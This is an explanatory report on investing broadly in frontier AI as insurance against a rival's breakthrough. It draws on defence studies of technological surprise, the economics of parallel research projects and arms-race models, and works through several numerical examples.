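# Broad investment in frontier AI as a precaution against a rival's breakthrough

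## The choice to insure against a rival's breakthrough

A government or company may invest in frontier AI because it fears a rival's breakthrough, before it has any evidence that the rival is ahead. A breakthrough here is an advance that changes relative power faster than the other side can respond. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, released or not, and the investment also pays for the chips, data centres and researchers behind them. As with fire insurance, the buyer need not expect the event it is guarding against, and a year without that event does not show that the spending was foolish.

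A hedge is spending that reduces the loss from a feared event when the spender does not know whether it will happen. A hedge against a rival's AI breakthrough is usually a pre-emptive investment, made before there is evidence of a rival's lead. It is often also a broad-front investment, spread over several technical approaches and supporting inputs instead of one favoured approach. Much of the money goes to latent capability, which is the people, tools and infrastructure that would let an actor quickly build something it has not yet built.

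An investor could build the same data centre to win the race, to make a profit, or to hedge against a rival's breakthrough. Coming second is a failure for someone who invests to win, but a hedger can accept it if the gap is short enough to survive. A hedge may also be worth buying even if it never earns anything, whereas an investment made for profit needs customers. Unlike a pre-emptive strike, which damages the rival's programme, a hedge changes only the buyer's own position.

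These motives mix in practice. The United States set up the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. Half a century later, in *DARPA Testimony 2011*, the agency's director, Dugan (2011), spoke to a congressional subcommittee of both creating and preventing strategic surprise. One budget paid for both, and an outsider reading it would have struggled to tell which spending was a precaution and which was meant to gain an advantage.

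### Where the idea comes from

There is no settled theory of the AI hedge, so anyone reasoning about it has to borrow from four literatures. Work on arms races examines how one side's military spending prompts the other's. The economics of research examines how to divide money among projects with unpredictable results. Defence officials and their advisers have written most of the literature on technological surprise. The fourth literature, on latent military capability, developed largely around nuclear weapons.

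Nuclear scholars have used the word "hedging" for decades in a narrower sense. Levite introduced the term "nuclear hedging" to explain the behaviour of many states that stopped short of a bomb. In Shellenberger's *How Nations Go Nuclear*, an interview with the political scientist Vipin Narang, hedging means developing the option to build a weapon, rather than sprinting to build one, hiding the work, or pursuing it under a patron's protection. Such behaviour is common. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts ten states that have obtained nuclear weapons and another 32 that have at some time had the latent capacity. But nuclear hedgers know that the bomb works and roughly how to make one, whereas AI hedgers are buying an option on something that may not exist and whose design nobody can specify. The nuclear record is therefore stronger evidence that states value options than that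 AI options are worth what they cost.

A broader version of the idea comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Strategic Latency*, Davis and Nacht (2018) use "strategic latency" to mean the potential of most technologies to serve both beneficial and harmful ends. They worry that an adversary could turn civilian work to military use. The same potential makes a hedge possible, since a country with strong civilian research already has part of its insurance against a rival's breakthrough.

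### What planners mean by surprise

George Heilmeier, then director of DARPA, gave an early account in "Guarding against Technological Surprise" (*Air University Review*, 1976). He distinguished at least five classes of surprise: systems based on new technology, of which the atomic bomb was his classic case; the direct use of little-known scientific principles; new technology that sharply improves an existing system, as in the jet fighter; new systems made from existing technology; and old systems in new roles, as when German crews used 88-millimetre anti-aircraft guns against tanks. Heilmeier thought the side that achieves surprise is seldom the only one with the technology, but has usually recognised sooner what it can do and acted on that.

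Later official studies broadly agree. In *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise* (John and Stein, 2010), a panel of the board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the mere existence of a new technology rarely surprises a nation. Surprise more often comes from a novel use of something familiar, or from an expected technology arriving unexpectedly soon.

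The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, starts from psychology: surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. Its committee adopted four types from the Defense Intelligence Agency:

- a major scientific or engineering breakthrough, which the committee considers rare;
- the revelation of another party's secret advance;
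- faster progress than anticipated in a known technology;
- a creative new use of available resources.

The committee thought research spending was particularly suited to responding to breakthroughs and unexpectedly fast progress. It did not say the same of secret advances, which is a difficulty for those who invest in AI as a hedge, because a secret advance is much of what they fear. Research can shorten the time needed to respond once the secret is out, but it does less to prevent a rival from keeping an advance secret.

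A breakthrough can surprise policymakers without surprising researchers. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, defines strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. Its main case is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek launched in 2025. R1 shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, who had been reading the Chinese papers. Policymakers had assumed that a country short of advanced chips could not compete, but DeepSeek's engineers had worked around the shortage by fitting their software closely to their hardware. Regular conversation with researchers would have removed much of that surprise at almost no cost. Better briefings would therefore meet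 some of the apparent need for insurance.

Experts disagree about how far better intelligence can prevent technological surprise. The strategist Michael Handel, whom the National Academies committee quotes, held in 1987 that good intelligence work can avert it. He also discussed German work on chaff, the metal strips that confuse radar. Germany tested something similar early in the Second World War but ended the programme for fear that Britain would learn of it. Britain then used chaff against German radar anyway. Handel concluded that one should assume the enemy knows as much as oneself and keep developing. The committee itself concluded that preparation can reduce the risk of surprise but cannot remove it. If Handel was right about intelligence, good spying protects much better than a hedge. The committee's view implies that the two work together, with some spending needed to cover whatever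 the analysts miss.

No country can prepare for every possible surprise, and the Defense Science Board's work is most useful on this problem. Its co-chairs, John and Stein, separate "known" surprises from "surprising" ones. Known surprises are the few that the country should have seen coming but did not adequately prepare for; in 2008 the board put space, cyber and nuclear threats in this group. Surprising surprises are the many that planners might have anticipated but that were buried among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities. In the co-chairs' judgement, the main failure in both groups is that people imagine the event but nobody decides whether to act on it or how much to spend. A decade later, the Defense Science Board (2019) was still examining which technical capabilities might be getting too little action.

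A rival's AI breakthrough does not fit neatly into either group. Officials and executives can identify the general possibility, as with a known surprise, but its method, date and effect are as obscure as those of a surprising one. This combination is a reason to consider broad investment, but it does not determine how much to invest.

Declining to insure can also be correct. *Creating Capability Surprise* (2009), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory briefing that adapts the board's findings, lists people's willingness to take the risk among the reasons for past surprises. A risk that turns out badly may still have been worth taking, and judging whether it was requires a rule that applies before the event.

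### The basic rule

Suppose that a rival's breakthrough has probability *p* over some period and would cost an unprepared actor *L*. Without a hedge, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A hedge costs *C* whatever happens. If the breakthrough comes, the hedge saves a share *r* of the loss, so the expected total becomes *C* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. The hedge is the cheaper course when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

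In an invented example, a rival's breakthrough has a 2% chance of happening and would cause a loss of $10,000 billion without preparation. Preparation costs $50 billion and would avoid 30% of that loss. The hedge is then worth 0.02 × 0.30 × $10,000 billion, or $60 billion, which is $10 billion more than it costs. If the chance is 0.5%, the same hedge is worth $15 billion, far less than it costs.

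| Chance of a rival breakthrough | Value of the hedge (billion dollars) | Value less the 50 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15 | −35 |
| 1% | 30 | −20 |
| 1.67% | 50 | 0 |
| 2% | 60 | +10 |
| 5% | 150 | +100 |

The probability *p* must cover the same period as the spending. If 50 billion buys one year of readiness, *p* has to be the chance of a breakthrough in that year. Someone who believes there is a 2% chance of a breakthrough over a decade, and pays 50 billion in each of the ten years, spends 500 billion for protection worth 60 billion.

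The cost is the easiest of the four quantities to determine because it appears in a budget. It should be net of ordinary revenue. If 30 billion of the 50 billion would be recovered that way, the hedge costs 20 billion, and the break-even probability falls from 1.67% to 0.67%. A company with paying customers can therefore insure itself more cheaply than a ministry can, but the insurance will be harder to identify in its accounts.

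The loss *L* is harder to estimate because it includes lost security and political independence as well as lost income. An actor that fears a single ruinous loss more than many small losses of the same total should use a larger figure. The National Academies committee judged that a missed innovation is more likely than a failed one to harm national security. This judgement supports taking *L* seriously, but the committee did not quantify it.

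Estimates of *r* depend on how much time there would be to use what the hedge has produced. Ron Lehman, in a chapter of the volume that Davis and Nacht edited, describes readiness as a set of options that rest on a technical base, and the choice as one between "pay me now" and "pay me later". His example of the base proving useful is the Polaris missile submarine. The US Navy could draw on a new, smaller warhead design and an attack submarine already under construction, which it cut in two to insert a section with sixteen missile tubes. The submarines went on patrol in two years, whereas a new design would have needed seven or more.

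Heilmeier was much less confident in latent capability. He expected future wars to be short and violent, with no time to mobilise industry, so existing forces would matter more than forces a country could build. Both men can be right about their own cases, because latent capability is worth a great deal when the follower has two years to respond and very little when it has two weeks. A planner who sets *r* = 30% is therefore making an assumption about how much time the follower will have.

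A fall of one-sixth in any one of *p*, *r* or *L* would wipe out the 10 billion margin in the example. Of the three, *p* has the widest plausible range and the least evidence behind it. Planners can learn something about *r* by rehearsing a response, but they have no series of past AI breakthroughs from which to estimate *p*.

Forecasts of new technology have been wrong in both directions. A 1937 American study did not predict radar, jet engines, nuclear weapons or electronic computers, all of which were in operation by 1957, according to Heilmeier's list of failures of foresight in Air University Review. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, at least five years earlier than American intelligence had estimated. Anyone relying on these two forecasts would have set *p* too low.

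Wes Spain, in the same collection from Davis and Nacht, examines the opposite error, overstating a threat. Experts had warned for decades that terrorists could kill thousands with biological weapons. Published reports since the Second World War record two successful uses of biological agents by non-state actors to harm civilians, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. Spain points to institutions and individuals with incentives to exaggerate some dangers and ignore others. The literature on surprise calls for the same caution, because much of it comes from people who run, advise or depend on research programmes. Spain also allows that a warning may fail to come true because governments heeded it, so even a long period with few attacks does not establish how great the danger was.

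Waiting for more data would not settle the question either. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a rival breakthrough at a constant 2% a year and another puts it at a constant 0.5%. Fifty years without a breakthrough would have a probability of about 36% if the first analyst is right and 78% if the second is. Those fifty years would favour the second analyst's estimate by only about two to one, and the two would have disagreed throughout about whether to spend the 50 billion.

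The rule also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, although a rival that sees the spending may increase its own. It leaves out hidden progress, which may keep the buyer from learning of a breakthrough until it is too late to use what the hedge has bought. And it counts only the loss from a rival's success, although the investment itself may add to a danger that both sides share.

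## Why uncertainty favours many lines of research

The rule *p* × *r* × *L* > *C* shows whether a hedge of a given size is worth buying, but not how to divide the money. A planner with $50 billion to hedge against a rival's AI breakthrough could put all of it into the method that looks best today or spread it over several. Economists who studied American weapons development in the 1950s and 1960s considered much the same choice, and one of them showed that starting two projects can cost less than starting one.

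### Starting several projects and dropping most of them

Richard Nelson was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that studied development policy for the US Air Force. His 1959 paper, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, presented a mathematical model of a policy RAND already favoured, which was to run competing projects through the early, cheaper stages of a programme. The policy suits programmes that seek a large technical advance, where nobody knows which design is best and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system.

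Nelson published a worked example in 1961, and half a century later Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, went back over it. An air force wants a new fighter and can build several prototypes at once, each for $10 million and all within 20 months. Tests then reveal whether a design is good, which has a 40% chance, or poor. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes $100 million and 50 months. The air force carries one design forward, choosing a good one if it has one. Nelson's assumptions give these averages:

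| Prototypes built at once | Cost (million dollars) | Time (months) | Cost with delay priced at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

The second prototype costs $10 million and saves $12 million on average, because it cuts the chance of having only poor designs from 60% to 36%, and a poor design costs $50 million more to finish. A third prototype costs more money than it saves, but it also saves enough time to be worth building if each month of delay costs $1 million.

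Scherer pointed out that Nelson had left out the obvious alternative of building one prototype and starting another only if the first is poor. With up to three prototypes in sequence, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Compared with building three at once, the sequence saves about $10 million but takes 19 months longer. Building three at once is therefore the better choice only if a month of delay costs more than about $540,000.

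Delay becomes seriously harmful to a hedger once the rival has broken through. Before then, slow work does little direct harm, but it raises the chance that the breakthrough will come before the hedger has tried the right method. An actor can try methods one after another if it expects years of warning, but has to invest in many of them early if it expects none.

Combining parallel and sequential work usually works better than either alone. In another of Scherer's calculations, each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year. If all the experiments must happen in a single year, the most profitable plan is to run 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. If a second round can be held back in case the first fails, the best plan allows up to 174 experiments and the chance rises to 83%. Four rounds raise it to 93%, but the third and fourth add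 little profit. Sequential work becomes more valuable when researchers learn from their failures, and parallel work does when ideas pass between projects. DuPont's search for nylon started broad and then narrowed. In 1934 its chemists made 81 polyamide compounds and took five into further experiments.

### Approaches that fail together

Suppose five approaches each have a 20% chance of producing an answer to the rival's breakthrough, and their outcomes are independent. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of at least one success. With four approaches, that chance would be 59%, so the fifth adds about 8 percentage points.

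Now suppose all five rest on one assumption, such as that a certain kind of model keeps improving as it grows, and that this assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 40% chance of success, and otherwise none can work. Each approach still has a 20% chance on its own, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46%. Adding more approaches that rest on the same assumption could not raise that chance above 50%.

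The difference can determine whether the hedge is worth buying. The earlier invented example had a 2% chance of losing $10,000 billion. If each approach costs $10 billion and a success with any one of them would save 45% of the loss, having a success is worth 0.02 × 0.45 × $10,000 billion, or $90 billion. Another approach is then worth adding if it contributes more than the $10 billion it costs.

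| Approaches | Chance of a success, independent | Value added by the last one (billion dollars) | Chance of a success, shared assumption | Value added by the last one (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18.0 | 20% | 18.0 |
| 2 | 36% | 14.4 | 32% | 10.8 |
| 3 | 49% | 11.5 | 39% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 59% | 9.2 | 44% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 67% | 7.4 | 46% | 2.3 |

The buyer should stop at three approaches if they are independent and at two if they share the assumption. All five would still be worth about $10 billion more than they cost if they are independent, but about $8 billion less if they share the assumption.

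An unlikely approach can therefore be a better investment than a likely one. If a funder already has four approaches that share the assumption, a fifth of the same kind adds 2.6 percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds, while an unrelated approach with only a 5% chance of success adds 2.8.

Investing in many approaches works as a precaution only if they can fail separately, and the number of projects may not show how much they depend on each other. Scherer warns that a single organisation may launch several projects but favour certain broad technical approaches, in which case more of its projects duplicate one another and the average payoff falls. The same can happen across an industry: five companies that train ever larger versions of similar models may be much closer to the 46% case than to the 67% case.

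### What rivalry does to the choice of projects

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, concluded that competition tends to produce too little variety in research. In their model, two firms each choose a project. Similar projects tend to succeed or fail together, and unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the firm that achieves it takes the whole reward. When one firm moves to a less similar project, the other becomes more likely to succeed where the first fails. This benefits society but not the first firm, so both firms choose projects that are too similar.

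This result depends on unusual projects costing more. Dasgupta and Maskin note that if firms could choose projects unlike their rival's at no extra cost, the projects would differ as much as society wanted. Other models give different results. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society care about correlation for its own sake. *The road not taken*, an article in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, presents a model in which fiercer competition increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication. It seems reasonable to assume that unusual projects cost more in AI, because chips, software and researchers' training have all developed around the prevailing methods. If so, companies will choose similar projects, and a government that wants at least one domestic success, whoever achieves it, will gain most by funding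 the methods its companies neglect.

A competitor's position in the race also affects which line of research it chooses. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two players with fixed budgets who each choose between two research paths. Players on the same path succeed or fail together. The leader has more to lose if the laggard catches up than it has to gain by pulling further ahead, so it wants to take the same path as the laggard. The laggard wants to take a different path, since it cannot close the gap on the same one. If one path is slightly more promising, the leader takes it more often and the laggard more often takes the weaker one, so the gap tends to grow. The result holds for two players whose paths are nearly equal in promise, and its basic form requires the leader to be well ahead. When one path is much better, both players take it.

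Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gave conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. Cabral and Anderson, in *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, added a condition under which both take risks as long as neither is too far ahead. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that is not far behind stays in the contest because a risky move might still let it catch up. A leader that wants insurance should therefore look most closely at methods that differ from its own and seem less promising.

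When a leader has to match the method a rival has found, the returns to studying more methods need not diminish, as they do when any success will do as a response. Suppose a rival has secretly picked one of five equally likely methods, and a method that works in one laboratory works in any other. A leader that has studied one of the five has a 20% chance of having studied the right one. Each further method adds 20 percentage points, so the fifth is worth as much as the first. Covering every rival's choice also becomes harder as the number of rivals grows. Cabral compares his model to a sailing race between two boats, in which the leader copies the other boat's course, and he suspects that research races with more than two players are much more complicated.

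### The case for concentration

Every approach in the example above received $10 billion and had a 20% chance of success. Dividing the $50 billion between two approaches instead is better only if the extra money raises each one's chance above 43%. If it raises the chance only to 30%, the two have a 51% chance of producing a success between them, and funding five remains better. But if no approach can work on less than $25 billion, none of the five can succeed. Dasgupta and Maskin, who argue for parallel research, accept that society should pursue one project where returns to scale outweigh the benefits of diversity.

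The advantage of a frontier AI training method may appear only in a very large model, and a developer that can afford one such training run cannot replace it with five that are each too small. Nelson's strategy needs prototypes that are informative as well as cheap. Small training runs are cheap, but they are informative only if the methods that work best at small scale also work best at large scale. If they do, a developer can test many ideas before concentrating its money on the last and most expensive step. Otherwise it has to concentrate its money earlier, when it knows less.

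When trials are expensive, it makes sense to fund fewer projects, but not necessarily only one. In the samples Scherer cites, the most profitable tenth of inventions earned between 48% and 93% of the profits. He simulated this as throwing darts at a board on which a few squares held most of the money. The best plan was to make at least 100 throws when each cost $4,000 or less, and between 15 and 40 when throws cost so much that the average plan came close to breaking even.

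### Large bets, small hedges and open options

Defence planners have tried to combine concentration with some breadth. *Defense Technology Strategy* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts from the fact that even a budget of more than $700 billion cannot cover every technology. It recommends putting most of the Pentagon's effort into adopting fast-improving digital technologies, including AI, and a smaller share into purely military ones such as hypersonic missiles. It also recommends small investments in "wild cards", technologies that looked unlikely to mature soon but would be revolutionary if they did, including artificial general intelligence, nanotechnology and quantum computing. These investments would serve as a hedge, give early warning and leave room to spend more if prospects improved.

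Small hedges of this kind cost far less than fully funding every line of research, but they protect the buyer only if it increases them in time. CNAS counted five Pentagon leaders who had publicly ranked technologies differently over several years, and one of them had amended his own list about four times in little more than two years. An organisation that changes its main priorities this often may be slow to notice when a small investment deserves more money.

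*Future Foundry*, an earlier CNAS report (2016), proposed an "optionality strategy", under which the Pentagon would hold a diverse portfolio of concepts and capabilities and draw on it when rivals adapted. The portfolio would also force adversaries to spend more on intelligence and innovation. FitzGerald and his co-authors thought that only the Pentagon had the size, money and managers for this. That view is hard to reconcile with CNAS's own later figures, which show American defence research falling from 36% of the world's research spending in 1960 to 3.7% in 2016. Most innovation now happens outside the department. In AI, then, a government's options depend heavily on what companies choose to develop, and if those companies crowd into the same lines of research, the government will have gaps in the others.

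*Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, a study of how project managers handle competing approaches, distinguishes keeping options open from hedging against an unsatisfactory result. A laboratory that keeps three people on a neglected method has kept an option open, but it has a hedge only if those people could produce something in time with whatever money arrives after the warning.

### Waiting to copy

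The cheapest response to a rival's breakthrough may be to let the rival pay for it and then imitate it. News that something works is valuable because it shows everyone else which path to take. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor which estimates that by the end of 1947 perhaps twenty-five organisations could have made one merely from knowing that it was possible. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) formally models this kind of learning, with a follower that has a related idea and can wait to see what the leader decides before acting. But waiting gives up the chance to influence a rival by committing early, and *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value* weighs that influence against the value of delay.

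How long copying takes puts a ceiling on the value of every hedge. Suppose the $10,000 billion loss in the running example builds up at $250 billion a month over the 40 months that an unprepared follower would need to catch up. A hedge that saves 30% of the loss does so by shortening the gap by 12 months. With the chance of a breakthrough still at 2%, the value of such a hedge falls in proportion to the catch-up time:

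| Catch-up time without a hedge (months) | Value of a hedge that removes 30% of the gap (billion dollars) | Value of a hedge that removes all of it (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 200 |
| 20 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 15 | 50 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 25 |

If followers can catch up in 10 months, even a perfect hedge is worth no more than the $50 billion it costs. If they can catch up in 5 months, no hedge is worth that price, however many approaches it covers. Evidence on how quickly AI developers catch up with one another therefore matters as much to the decision as estimates of *p*.

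The calculation's weakest assumption is that harm builds up evenly. If a rival could do most of the damage in the first month, catching up quickly would help little, and the value of a hedge would depend on its being ready at once. Waiting to copy a breakthrough also fails if the rival keeps it secret. An actor that plans to copy still has to pay for people and equipment good enough to do it. The organisations that could have made a transistor in 1947 already had advanced semiconductor research, and a firm without such research would have gained much less from news of the invention.

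### Which breadth guards against a new algorithm

Broad investment in AI can mean working on many algorithms, stockpiling many inputs or developing AI for many uses, and each protects against a different surprise.

Research on many different algorithms is the most direct precaution against an unforeseen algorithmic advance. Variants of one kind of model add little to each other because they share the same assumptions. A research group working on something quite different adds more, even if its own chance of success is small. The portfolio may well miss the new method, since nobody can list unforeseen methods in advance. But the groups can still provide people who can understand and reproduce an unfamiliar result when it appears, which shortens the time needed to catch up even if all the groups' own projects have failed.

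Chips, electric power and skilled researchers are useful under many different methods, so they are a good investment when nobody knows which method will win. They cannot supply the idea behind a rival's breakthrough, but they let a follower exploit it quickly once somebody has published, leaked or rediscovered it. Specialised chips are harder to adapt to a new method than researchers are. A new algorithm might need much less computing power, or a different sort of chip, and a large stock of today's chips would then lose part of its value just when its owner needed it. DeepSeek's success in working around a chip shortage was a mild example.

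Investing in many uses of AI, with separate programmes for medicine, logistics and cyber defence, for example, guards against a rival being first to apply a familiar technology. The earlier studies of surprise found that this happens more often than a scientific breakthrough. Such investment gives little protection against a new algorithm, since the programmes may all run on the same underlying model and would then become outdated together.

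A hedge against an unforeseen algorithm would therefore include both small research groups whose methods rest on different basic assumptions and a reserve of researchers and computing capacity that can move quickly to whatever works. It is easy to overestimate this reserve. A company may own enough chips to train a model with the new method but have promised nearly all of them to paying customers, and it could then use only the capacity it can take back.

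## How rivals react to each other's investment

If a rival responds to a hedge by spending more, the hedge raises *p*, the chance of the breakthrough it insures against. In the running example, the expected loss is $200 billion without a hedge and $140 billion with one that saves 30% of the loss. If the rival responds and its chance of a breakthrough rises from 2% to 3%, the expected loss with the hedge is 0.03 × 0.70 × $10,000 billion, or $210 billion. That is $10 billion more than with no hedge, even before adding the hedge's $50 billion cost.

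| Rival's chance after the hedge | Expected loss (billion dollars) | Loss plus cost of the hedge | Compared with no hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 105 | 155 | 45 better |
| 2% | 140 | 190 | 10 better |
| 2.14% | 150 | 200 | no difference |
| 2.5% | 175 | 225 | 25 worse |
| 3% | 210 | 260 | 60 worse |

A rise of about one-seventh of a percentage point is enough to cancel the hedge's advantage. If *a* is the amount by which the hedge raises the rival's chance, the rule becomes

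*p* × *r* × *L* − *a* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *C*

The new term shrinks as *r* grows, so a very effective hedge can be worth buying even if the rival reacts strongly. If the hedge saved 60% of the loss instead of 30%, it would still be worth buying with the rival's chance at 3%, since the total would be $170 billion. The top row of the table covers a rival that reduces its effort when it sees the hedge. Whether a rival speeds up or slows down therefore deserves at least as much study as the hedge's technical merits.

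### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, traced this to international anarchy, the lack of any authority above states that could protect them. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Glaser describes Jervis's "spiral model", in which states that want only security still end up competing and damage their relations in the process.

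Jervis found that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. These two conditions combine into four possible worlds, the worst being the one where attack has the advantage and all preparations look alike. In the best, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone, because defence has the advantage and others can recognise its preparations as defensive.

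Most of what an AI hedger buys, including data centres, would look to rivals just like an attempt to win. Some purchases are more clearly defensive, such as more secure computer networks, which reduce the harm that a rival's advance could do and give the rival little to fear. A hedger worried about provocation could buy as much of *r* as possible in this form, although secure networks will not help it reproduce a new algorithm.

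### Responding to what a rival might build

A state can react to a rival before it sees a weapon or even a programme to build one. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who advised American presidents on science, argued in *The Military Innovation System and the Qualitative Arms Race* (1975) that weapons take so long to develop that each side has to respond to what the other might build.

Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop and outsiders can detect the programme after six. A state that waits for evidence, and then works just as fast, will have its own weapon six years after the rival. To avoid that gap, it has to start on suspicion alone. The rival is in the same position. Each side may then be responding to a project that the other has not begun, and each new programme becomes evidence that the other side's suspicion was right.

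The length of the gap in this example depends on how long a programme stays hidden, and ten years of development leave a lot of time to hide it. Brooks's argument is weaker for AI models, which developers can train in months, but it remains strong for chip factories, power supply and large data centres, which take years to build. A hedger worried about long delays therefore has more reason to start early on infrastructure than on any particular model.

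Brooks's argument also makes *a* harder to calculate. If the rival assumes that its opponent is investing, it has already reacted, and *p* includes that reaction whether or not the opponent invests. Actual spending then adds little to the danger, but quietly holding back would not reduce it either, because the rival would go on preparing for a programme that does not exist.

### Why the side that is behind may spend more

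Vally Koubi's "Military Technology Races" (*International Organization*, 1999) presents a formal model of two states competing to develop better weapons in stages. A state that spends more on research is more likely to complete its current stage, but no amount of spending guarantees that it will. Her main result is that the state that is behind spends more than the leader.

An invented example, much simpler than her model, shows how this can happen. Two states each try to advance by one step in a year. Being level is worth nothing to either. Being one step behind costs a state $100 billion in lost security, and being two steps behind costs $120 billion. A one-step lead is worth $40 billion and a two-step lead $50 billion. A 10% chance of advancing costs $1 billion, a 50% chance costs $25 billion, and in general the cost rises with the square of the chance. If each state spends the amount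 that serves it best given what the other spends, the results are:

| Position | Spending (billion dollars) | Chance of advancing a step |
|---|---|---|
| One step behind | 20.5 | 45% |
| Level | 8.2 | 29% |
| One step ahead | 1.4 | 12% |

The laggard spends the most because it has the most to gain from a step forward. Drawing level removes a loss of $100 billion, while the leader would gain only $10 billion by extending its lead. When the two states are tied, both spend partly out of fear of falling behind. Each would spend $4 billion to get ahead if it knew its rival would stand still, and the possibility that the rival will advance roughly doubles that amount.

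The table also shows how a hedge can backfire. If one of two level states moves a step ahead as a precaution, the other raises its spending from $8.2 billion to $20.5 billion, and its chance of an advance rises from 29% to 45%. The state that moved ahead can relax, but it has increased *p* by making its rival more likely to advance.

This pattern depends on the race continuing after someone takes the lead. If a two-step lead is instead close to final, worth $250 billion to the leader and costing the laggard $200 billion, the leader spends $39 billion and the laggard $25 billion. Economists have found similar behavior in patent races, where the first to finish takes the whole prize and a follower may give up. So a hedger who expects a long competition should expect a laggard to react strongly, while one who expects a single decisive breakthrough should worry more about the leader.

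Koubi tested her model on the American and Soviet race in ballistic missiles and missile defences. The race suits the model well because it had two main competitors, successive generations of weapons and a lead that changed hands. But it is only one rivalry, and domestic politics and war plans also influenced both countries' budgets. The model predicts that the side that is behind will increase its spending, though other explanations predict this too.

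Koubi also assumed that each side knows how far the other has progressed. In the invented example, a leader that wrongly believed it was a step behind would want to spend about fifteen times as much as one that knew it was ahead.

### How a small doubt can make everyone arm

Knowing a rival's position does not reveal what the rival wants. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two players who decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons, each knowing its own inclination to arm but not the other's. Almost certainly, both would most prefer that neither arm, though each would want weapons if it expected the other to get them. There is also a small chance that a player would arm whatever the other did. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no player would want to change alone, is for both to arm for certain.

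In a simplified version that can be worked by hand, each actor's cost of arming is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only that actor knows it. Arming gains 0.05 if the rival is unarmed and avoids a loss of *d* if the rival is armed. The 5% of actors with a cost below 0.05 arm in any case, because the gain exceeds their cost even when the rival is unarmed. The other 95% would prefer that nobody armed.

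If *d* = 1.1, an actor that expects 5% of possible rivals to arm values its own weapons at 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.1, or about 0.10. The 10% of actors with costs below 0.10 therefore arm. But a 10% chance of meeting an armed rival makes weapons worth about 0.16, so the share rises again. The share passes a quarter at the fifth step of this reasoning and half at the ninth, and it reaches 100% at the fifteenth. Each actor can work through these steps before making its single choice, so no time needs to pass between them.

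With *d* = 0.6, the share starts at the same 5% but soon levels off, rising to 7.8%, then 9.3%, then 10.1%, and settling at 11%. For any *d* up to 1, it settles at 0.05 ÷ (1.05 − *d*).

| Loss *d* from facing an armed rival unarmed | Share of actors that arm |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.6 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 100% |

When *d*, the loss from being caught unprepared, is 1.1, the number of actors who are sure to arm hardly matters. If arming against an unarmed rival gained 0.001 instead of 0.05, only one actor in a thousand would be sure to arm, and everyone would still end up armed. Baliga and Sjöström called this a multiplier effect in the 2001 working paper that preceded the published article. The size of *d* matters far more. When it exceeds every actor's cost of arming, nobody has a firm reason to stay unarmed. At *d* = 0.6, the fear stops spreading because many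 actors find weapons too expensive even when they are worried.

For an AI hedger, *d* is the loss that preparation would avoid, *r* × *L*. The same large losses that justify a hedge under the basic rule also let a small doubt spread. Two governments could each buy an enormous hedge because each correctly reasons that the other might, even though 95 out of 100 governments would prefer that neither did.

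Talking can help rivals avoid an arms race, even when their messages are free to send and not binding, which economists call "cheap talk". Baliga and Sjöström (2004) found that if players who always arm are rare enough, adding a round of cheap talk creates an equilibrium in which the chance of an arms race is close to zero. This is surprising because, in the simplified version of the model, every player prefers an unarmed rival, so even one that intends to arm would promise restraint. A bare promise therefore carries no information, and useful talk has to be more elaborate. The players may also fail to reach the good equilibrium, since they can always ignore each other's messages, which leaves them where they started. Messages are harder to ignore when sending them requires a sacrifice.

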